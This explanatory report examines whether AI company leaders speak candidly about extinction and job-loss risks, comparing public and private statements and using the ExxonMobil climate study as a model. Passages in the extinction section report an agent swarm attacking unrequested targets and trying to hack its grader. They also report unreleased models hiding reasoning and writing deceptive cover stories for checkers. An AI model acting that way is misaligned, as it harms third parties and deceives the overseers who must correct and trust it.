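# How candid AI leaders are about the risks of their own technology

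## What candour about risk means and how it can be checked

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often talk about the harm their products might do, from lost jobs and damaged mental health to human extinction. But a chief executive might tell a conference that a danger is under control and, the same week, tell staff that it frightens her. People outside the company would hear only the conference speech. To judge her candour, they would need some way to learn what she told staff, and they would then have to decide what that remark proves, if anything.

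In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons online. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while voicing fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was alleging understatement, a public account that makes a risk look smaller than insiders think it is. Other critics suspect overstatement. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that AI executives play up the distant chance of wiping out civilization because such talk draws lawmakers away from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that already exist. His evidence, which is circumstantial, is that some executives called for a pause on new models in 2023 and none of them paused. Public speeches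 alone cannot settle either allegation, because both are about what leaders privately believe.

A few companies and people recur in these disputes. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, who once worked there, runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. People in the field call these companies frontier labs because they build the most capable general AI models. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appears mainly in disputes about child safety. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with its leaders and started a rival, xAI.

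### Lies, omissions and honest mistakes

Candour about a risk means saying what one believes or knows about it, including what hurts one's own interests, to the people who need to know. This requires more than not lying. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement he believes to be false and intends his listener to believe it. Whether the statement is actually false doesn't matter, so an official who sincerely but wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied.

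A leader who leaves out damaging information makes no statement about it, and so has not lied under this definition. Philosophers disagree over whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them. The dispute hardly matters for candour, because a user who never hears of a known danger can't guard against it.

Vague wording falls between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "palters", true statements meant to plant a false belief, and gives the example of Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", where the present tense kept the statement true while suggesting there had never been one. Corporate versions tend to be blander. An executive could say "We take safety very seriously" whether she put the chance of disaster at one in a million or one in five.

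A change of position or a failed forecast can also look like a lack of candour without being one. An executive who predicts mass unemployment in spring and plays it down in autumn may have changed her mind for good reasons. The reversal is suspicious only if her private view did not change. A failed forecast reflects badly on the forecaster's judgement, but it is not by itself evidence about honesty.

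Disagreement among insiders is harder to assess, because a company's thousands of employees don't all believe the same thing. After Coxon's post, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but added that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). If a worried engineer's message leaks while the chief executive sounds calm, the two may just disagree. It becomes a question of candour if the chief executive knew of the engineer's warning and told the public that nobody had raised one.

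### Same claim, same speaker, same period

A gap here means a difference between a public statement and an internal view. The internal view is what a leader or a company's staff believe or have been told, as far as private words or documents reveal it. The comparison is fair only if both concern the same claim, come from the same speaker or company, and date from about the same time.

Each condition rules out a common mistake. A person can sincerely believe both that "AI could one day end humanity" and that "our current model is safe to use", because these are different claims. A researcher's private fear is weak evidence of what a chief executive believed when she spoke. AI models change so much within a year that a worried email from 2023 is little evidence of whether a speech in 2026 was honest.

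Coxon's accusation lacks the detail needed to check it. His post names no executive, compares no private remark with a public one and gives no dates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct" and estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. His reply was candid and posted under his own name, but it doesn't let anyone check whether a particular executive had told reporters something milder.

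A pair of statements that meets all three conditions proves only that a gap exists. Calling it a lie requires evidence of what the speaker was thinking when she spoke.

### Which private evidence deserves most weight

Internal working documents written before any dispute began deserve the most weight, because staff wrote them to do their jobs, usually without outside readers in mind. But outsiders seldom see the whole file, since a litigant, a journalist or the company itself picks what to release. Ten alarming pages would mislead readers if the rest of a thousand-page file were calm. Staff also write memos to persuade, and may have reason to exaggerate a risk to win a bigger safety budget or play it down to get a product launched.

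Sworn testimony ranks a little lower because witnesses often speak years after the events, after coaching, and with a stake in who wins. Court records about OpenAI are still very useful, because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can press for names and dates.

Leaked memos show what a leader told staff on a given day, which may differ from what the leader thought on reflection. In early March 2026 somebody leaked a post that Amodei had written to Anthropic employees during a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), he called OpenAI's approach to its own Pentagon deal "safety theater" and described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone, explained that he had written the post within hours of a chaotic run of announcements, and added that it did not reflect his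 "careful or considered views". Neither text is a reliable guide to his beliefs, because he wrote the memo on a bad day for employees who were upset, and the apology while trying to calm a government, stating in it that escalation was not in Anthropic's interest. The memo is still good evidence of what he was willing to tell his own staff.

Investors can sue a company over false statements in its prospectus, the document it files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Lawyers therefore list nearly every conceivable risk, and a reader can't tell which ones worry the company's managers.

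Named former employees can at least answer questions, and others can weigh their motives, which may include a grudge or a cause to promote. They may also have given up money to speak. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon quit two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, which removes the suspicion that he was talking up the company's value. But he disclosed little. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not revealing non-public information" about either Anthropic or OpenAI, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that he gave no specific instances of negligence for anyone to correct.

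Anonymous sources come last. Readers can't judge the motives of a person they can't identify, and have to trust the reporter's judgement instead.

This order is only a rule of thumb, because a dated memo in an executive's own words is better evidence than an evasive answer under oath.

### A strong case: ExxonMobil and climate change

The best-known careful comparison of what a company knew with what it told the public concerns the oil company ExxonMobil. When journalists accused it in 2015 of having misled people about global warming, the company published some of its internal papers and a list of its scientists' articles, and invited critics to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Two Harvard historians of science, Supran and Oreskes (2017), did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They collected 187 documents: internal papers, peer-reviewed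 articles, other publications such as speeches and conference reports, and "advertorials", advertisements in the style of opinion pieces that the company ran in *The New York Times*.

They marked the relevant passages in each document as accepting that humans are warming the planet, doubting it, or taking no position, and then gave each document an overall verdict. One author coded everything. As a check, both authors independently coded a random sample of 36 documents, and they agreed on the overall verdict for 89% of them.

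Doubt is a normal part of science, so they also needed a rule for when it stopped being reasonable. They excused doubt about each claim up to the year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded it was true. That year was 1990 for the claim that warming was real and 1995 for the claim that humans were causing it. The percentages below leave out documents that took no position.

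| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted human-caused warming | Unreasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% | at most 5% |
| Peer-reviewed articles | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
| Newspaper advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

The 80% figure for internal papers depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without it, 61% of the internal papers that took a position were mixed, accepting that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but stressing how much remained uncertain. The contrast does not depend on the rule, however. Of the documents from 1977 to 1996 that took a position, excluding advertorials, 83% accepted human-caused warming at least in part, with or without the rule.

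Timing is a bigger difficulty. The advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, and Supran and Oreskes noted in a 2020 addendum that, of the 20 internal papers that took a position, only four date from those years. Most of the internal papers are therefore too early to count against the advertorials under the test of same claim, same speaker and same period. The scientific articles provide evidence from the right period. In 2004 one ExxonMobil article treated carbon dioxide from human activity as a contributor to warming. In an advertorial the same year, the company told newspaper readers that scientific uncertainties still prevented objective judgements about the human role in recent climate change.

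Those articles were public, and Supran and Oreskes accept that the company did not suppress climate science. But they estimate that a typical article reached tens to hundreds of readers, while the advertorials reached millions. A company can publish the truth and still lack candour if it does so where the people who need it are unlikely to see it.

ExxonMobil's main objection was that the study had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research, although the two were separate companies until 1999. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported that the ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup made this argument, and also objected that the study had used a small selection of advertorials that the campaign group Greenpeace had picked. The first objection is serious, because a contradiction between two separate companies doesn't show that either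 was insincere.

The addendum addresses most of this criticism. Supran and Oreskes searched far more widely, through 1,448 advertisements, and found that 72% of those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position expressed doubt, somewhat below the original 81%. Of the merged company's 16 advertorials from 2000 to 2004 that took a position, 12 cast doubt on human-caused warming. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) also cites evidence of what Mobil itself knew, an internal report from 1983 which warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the world by 3 to 6 °F.

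Supran and Oreskes have answered a second objection less well. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* describes a review of the study by Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor whom ExxonMobil paid to write it. She pointed out that the investigators coded the documents themselves, and that Oreskes had declared on Twitter in 2015 that Exxon misled the public. She wrote that coders should ideally not know what the researchers hope to find. Supran and Oreskes replied that the company had hired her and that no peer-reviewed journal had published her review. Both points are true, but the coders still knew what the study hoped to find. The 89% agreement doesn't rule out bias either, since two people with the same expectation can agree because they lean the same way. It does help that Supran and Oreskes published the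 quotations behind every verdict and that ExxonMobil, by their account, has not disputed any of them. Bias would also have to be enormous to produce a difference between 2% and 81%.

### What is missing for AI companies

No archive like this exists for any AI company, but researchers can study what companies say in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did so for 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged in public documents that AI can discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these figures as evidence of concealment, because a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention a risk and do nothing, and outsiders cannot see which. The sample does not include OpenAI or Anthropic,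 which were not listed when the researchers drew it.

AI companies' private statements about risk have come out in pieces, through lawsuits, leaks and resignations, usually because somebody wanted a particular piece to be seen. Exxon's memos from the late 1970s took more than 35 years to reach the public, and no AI company has existed in its present form for anywhere near that long. Supran and Oreskes could also use the IPCC's dates to say when doubt about warming stopped being reasonable. AI has no equivalent, because experts still disagree widely about its gravest risks, so an executive who sounds relaxed about them in public may well be relaxed in private too. For now, the evidence on AI companies is enough to compare particular statements, but not to calculate percentages as Supran and Oreskes did.

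## What AI leaders say about human extinction in public and in private

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. Huamani (2026) reported in *Gambling with our lives* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

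Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and accused executives of playing down that fear to the press. Replies from Coxon's colleagues confirm that the fear exists but not that executives play it down, though the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, took them as confirmation of both claims.

Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, "could happen in the next few years", as Axios reported. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed far more than they differed. They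 were stating the fear under their own names, but none of them said that he or anyone else had given reporters a milder version, as Coxon accused senior people of doing.

Others had done so before Coxon, so if executives had been softening their language, some had stopped by the time he resigned. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a passage in which Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

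Anthropic's press office was blander in its official statement to CBS, referring to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. That is compatible with Hubinger's admission, because the best safeguards in an industry can still be inadequate. But someone who read only the statement would have been much less worried than someone who read Hubinger.

Coxon left Anthropic two months too early to keep any of his shares in it, which makes his account more credible. He still owns shares in OpenAI, Axios reported, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with human lives is unlikely to raise their price. His short stay at Anthropic is a bigger weakness, because four months on a pretraining team gave him little time to learn how its executives talk among themselves. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about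 what the pressure to race would lead to later.

### Sam Altman's language since 2015

Sam Altman wrote about human extinction before OpenAI existed, so his statements are the easiest to track over time. In February 2015 he opened a post on his blog by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he said in public that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The newsletter Obsolete includes both remarks in a collection of technology executives' statements on the subject.

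Some of Altman's private emails from the same year are public because Musk later sued OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. In another email, which Obsolete quotes from Musk's lawsuit, he promised that their planned laboratory would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The emails don't contradict the blog post, but they are more guarded than they look. Musk was already known for his alarm about AI and Altman wanted his backing, so Altman had reason to sound responsible whatever he believed.

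Altman's public wording changed repeatedly after ChatGPT made him famous. Obsolete collected most of the earlier statements in the table below. Those from September 2026 come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and from an interview summarised in Umoh's Fortune article, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026).

| Date | Occasion | What Altman said or signed |
|---|---|---|
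| January 2023 | Public question session | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| May 2023 | Senate hearing, under oath | No mention of extinction in answer to a similar question |
| May 2023 | One-sentence public statement | Reducing the risk of extinction "should be a global priority" |
| November 2023 | Interview | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| September 2024 | Essay, *The Intelligence Age* | No mention of extinction; names only disruption to jobs |
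| December 2024 | *New York Times* conference | Human-level AI will "matter much less" than people think |
| September 2026 | Interviews with Axios and Fortune | "We are just sailing in unknown waters"; AI could escape human control |

At the Senate hearing, Altman left out under oath the fear of human extinction that he had voiced freely four months earlier. But in the same month as the hearing, he signed the best-known warning on the subject, a statement from the non-profit Center for AI Safety that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it too, as did hundreds of researchers, academics and other executives. Since Altman signed a public warning, he was probably not trying to hide his fear from lawmakers, though the senators were still entitled to hear it from him when they asked.

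His November 2023 remark is also less of a reversal than it seems, because someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance of happening can truthfully call it the worst case and say he doesn't expect it.

That does not explain Altman's answer in December 2024, when a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if AI became smarter than people or decided to take over. He said that the internet and society are already smarter than any one person, and that people are "already good at working with tools, institutions, structures" of this kind. Having written the 2015 blog post, he would have known that the interviewer was asking about a different kind of danger.

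Altman gave a partial reason for his milder tone that month. He said human-level AI would arrive sooner than most people expected, but that many of the safety concerns applied to the longer period between then and superintelligence. On this reading, his belief in the danger hardly changed after 2015, and he only expected it to come later. Obsolete connects the change in tone with OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's growing power. We would need private remarks from 2024 to tell these explanations apart, and the emails to Musk were written nine years earlier.

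His position on regulation changed more than his account of the danger. In May 2023 he urged Congress to regulate AI. That November he told a panel that current models were fine and that heavy regulation would probably be unnecessary "for the next couple of generations". When he testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he opposed making companies obtain government approval before they release a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News, reports that by September 2026 he and Amodei were both calling for regulation and for independent tests before release. His views on regulation are poor evidence of how much he feared extinction, because a person can fear future models and still think that rules for present ones would do more harm than good, and because models were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023.

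### Dario Amodei's estimate and his call to slow down

In October 2023, Amodei told a podcast that he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. People in the industry call such a number p(doom), a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. He was counting failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, conflict between them, and a society unable to cope. His figure covers much more than extinction, so it is not directly comparable with Hubinger's 10% or with the 10% to 20% that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given for extinction alone.

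In November 2024 an interviewer asked Amodei for his current figure. He said he had never liked the term, talked about measuring risks as they came up without disturbing the economic benefits, and ended by saying "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". The following year he again gave a number, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

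So he gave nearly the same estimate before and after the interview in which he declined to give one. He may have been more hopeful in between, but more likely his belief stayed about the same and only his tone changed. A month before that interview, he had published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a roughly 14,000-word essay on how good a future with AI could be, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Someone who heard only the 2024 interview would not have guessed that he had recently put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster as high as one in four.

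His change of mind about slowing down is different, because he announced and explained it. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

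He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Both of his reasons for slowing down arose after the 2024 interview, so they can explain his position without assuming that he had secretly wanted to slow down all along.

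Amodei sounded more confident in November 2026, the same season Anthropic sold shares to the public with a prospectus that included its own list of risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and wrote that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This doesn't strictly contradict the 25% estimate, which had to allow for people making the wrong choices. It doesn't contradict Hubinger either, since a problem can be solvable while nobody is on track to solve it. But Hubinger's statement is more informative, because it describes how far along the work is.

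### Secondhand accounts of private conversations

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, says he has heard chief executives speak more frankly in private. Around the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told NDTV that pretty much all the leading chief executives had admitted an enormous risk to humanity, and that privately they would say, "I wish I could stop". According to Russell, only Amodei had said so publicly. Russell also said that another chief executive, whom he did not name, had told him the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because only that would get governments to regulate.

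In the other interview, which NDTV also carried, Russell said he believed that each of these leaders wanted to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did so alone. According to PC Gamer, he testified that one of these leaders, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis, had expressed very similar concerns and described a race that they could not pull out of.

This is the most direct evidence of understatement by chief executives, since Russell says he was in the conversations. But he leads an association that campaigns for safer AI, and people often tell a campaigner what he wants to hear. His summaries may also be loose. He says Amodei has publicly wished he could stop, but Amodei called stopping undesirable in his November essay. The gap Russell described between private and public statements has since narrowed. When he spoke in February, chief executives were mostly telling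 him in private that they wanted to slow down. By September, both Altman and Amodei were arguing for it in public.

Employees have described their bosses less favorably to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed those models could safely be released. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people checking it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

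Researchers and other employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Marks may have meant senior researchers, or fear about the coming years, while Mills's sources meant executives and particular models. But if Mills's sources are right, some executives sound calmer than their staff because they are less worried. That would be a failure of judgement rather than candour, unless they told the public that their staff agreed with them.

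An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed what her sources said about the models. Mills does not say how many sources support each claim, so "many employees" could mean a large minority or a vocal few. She notes that the leaders had also spoken about such risks in public. Her sources went further mainly in their claims about particular unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

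### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some critics think the companies overstate the danger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a view Amodei denies holding. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the prospect of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

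The suspicion is reasonable, because warning that a product could end civilisation makes it sound capable enough to do a company's accounts, and strict rules might shut out smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. ABC News published the Associated Press (AP) analysis in late September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares and midterm elections were near. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The companies replied that their conduct showed otherwise. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

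However, a motive is not evidence of insincerity, and the historical record counts against insincerity. Amodei and Altman both began talking about these risks before they had an AI product to advertise. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in technology at the time. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. Altman published his blog post seven years before ChatGPT was released.

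Alexander also argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". The experts' agreement makes the warnings more credible, but it doesn't show what a chief executive believes.

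The same is true of costly resignations. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Both were evidently sincere. But the executives they left behind kept their shares, so the resignations are only indirect evidence of those executives' sincerity, through what the leavers report having heard. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes an employee of one leading AI company who had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". That account is anonymous, but it agrees with Russell's and Coxon's.

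Alexander goes too far when he calls the marketing story "clearly false". Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still choose when to say so, or favour the remedy that suits his company. To show that an executive overstates a danger he calls grave in public, a critic would need a private remark in which the executive treats it as minor.

In May 2023, the software firm Humanloop published a summary of a conversation with Altman. According to the summary, he "didn't think existing models were dangerous" and thought that regulating or banning them would be a big mistake, though he wanted rules for future models. Humanloop later replaced the summary with a notice that it had removed the text at OpenAI's request. Altman was asking Congress to regulate AI that same month, but his private remarks conflict with his public ones less than they appear to, because the extinction statement was also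 about the future. OpenAI would have served the public better by leaving the summary up, since it would have corrected anyone who assumed that he was frightened of the models then on sale.

Another reply is that if talk of extinction sold AI, the richest technology firms should be using it. Obsolete showed in 2024 that most of their leaders instead played down the risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and said in 2024 that nothing the field would work on in the following year came close to such risks. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an all-powerful AI killing everyone "overhyped". Huang told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it.

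This is a good answer to the claim that the whole industry profits from fear, but a weaker one to Huang's complaint about Anthropic. Huang and Anthropic could each be saying what suits their business. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds AI and would lose customers if governments allowed only a few laboratories to continue, while a laboratory that expected to be among those few might gain.

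Public knowledge of these leaders' private views is patchy. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him that the danger was exaggerated, and did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Whatever his motive, he said the same thing in private as in public. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, may be different. Several sources have told reporters that he thinks AI could replace humanity and dismisses efforts to prevent it as "sentimental nonsense". If they are right, his view is more alarming than that of almost anyone else quoted here, and the public knows of it only secondhand.

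### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Some critics object to executives' talk of extinction whether or not it is sincere. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that "regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe", such talk is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harms AI already does. She points out that the warnings of September 2026 came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly told the Associated Press that military AI systems "are already used to kill people" and that companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats.

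Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, offers some evidence that the subject did change. He says that neither a 2016 US government document on AI risk nor a 2021 European Commission one mentions the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The order of events fits his argument, but ChatGPT was released during this period, and lawmakers might have started worrying about more powerful AI without prompting from executives.

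In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument and tested its premises. One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused it. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the boom then made people worry. Extra investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. In response to the claim that executives dominate the debate, they note that many academics and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement without sharing the executives' interests. Uuk is not a neutral party, since he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

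Their analysis covers the debate as a whole, while Shoker's complaint is narrower. An executive who sincerely fears extinction in the 2030s may still prefer that subject to questions about what the military is doing with AI now. If he talks about extinction at length but avoids questions about military use, he is candid about only one of the two risks.

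## Job forecasts in 2025 and the retreat from them in 2026

Forecasts about jobs are easier to test than forecasts of human extinction, because governments count the unemployed every month and some AI leaders have attached numbers and dates to their predictions. In 2025 and early 2026, several of them warned that AI would soon take over much of office work. By the summer of 2026, most of the same people sounded calmer. It is hard to tell from their statements alone whether they were admitting a mistake, as honest forecasters should, or reassuring nervous customers.

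### Amodei's forecast of May 2025

Dario Amodei made the best-known prediction. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said in an interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" this, and said that the makers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

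Journalists have often repeated Amodei's forecast in a stronger form. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs prophecies*, says he predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, says he predicted the loss of all of them. He was talking only about entry-level jobs. He also said "could" and gave no probability, so it is unclear whether he thought the outcome was likely or merely possible. The forecast was still extreme, and Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts it with the much steadier predictions of established forecasters.

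Axios offered some support for the charge of sugar-coating. Its reporters wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told them of the same concern, and that Amodei was the one who agreed to go on the record. But they named none of these executives and quoted none of their remarks, so nobody can compare what they said privately with what they said in public. At least one other executive had already spoken publicly. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer.

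Amodei had spent the day of the interview on stage, promoting what his new models could do. He acknowledged the contradiction to Axios and suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, adding that it was obviously not in his economic interest. The proposal is weak evidence of sincerity, since it would cost Anthropic nothing unless Congress adopted it.

He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low wages.

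### The change of tone in 2026

Amodei's tone softened in early May 2026, around the time of an Anthropic briefing for the financial industry in New York. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as changing the narrative. Amodei now said that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the other 10%, which would grow to fill their working day, making them about ten times as productive.

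This is a version of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because cheaper steam power had more uses. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. But The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that companies could also do the same work with fewer resources, which "leads to things like layoffs".

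Sam Altman went further on 26 May, in an interview with Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions", but "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) includes a qualification that many headlines left out. Altman said he had talked about job losses because he saw a real risk, "and it still may", apparently meaning that the risk might yet come true.

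He was also retreating from a milder position than Amodei's. In June 2025 he had said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of jobs will go away", but that people had always been good at finding new things to do and he expected that to continue. Axios had cited him in May 2025 as an optimist, in contrast to Amodei. His admission was therefore more about how fast jobs would be lost than about whether people would eventually find work.

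He gave weak reasons, and Reuters noted that he cited no jobs figures. He described an experiment in which an AI answered his emails and Slack messages under the label "this is Sam's AI". He then went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with people. That may well be true, but a chief executive's experience with his own messages is weak evidence about the job prospects of junior accountants.

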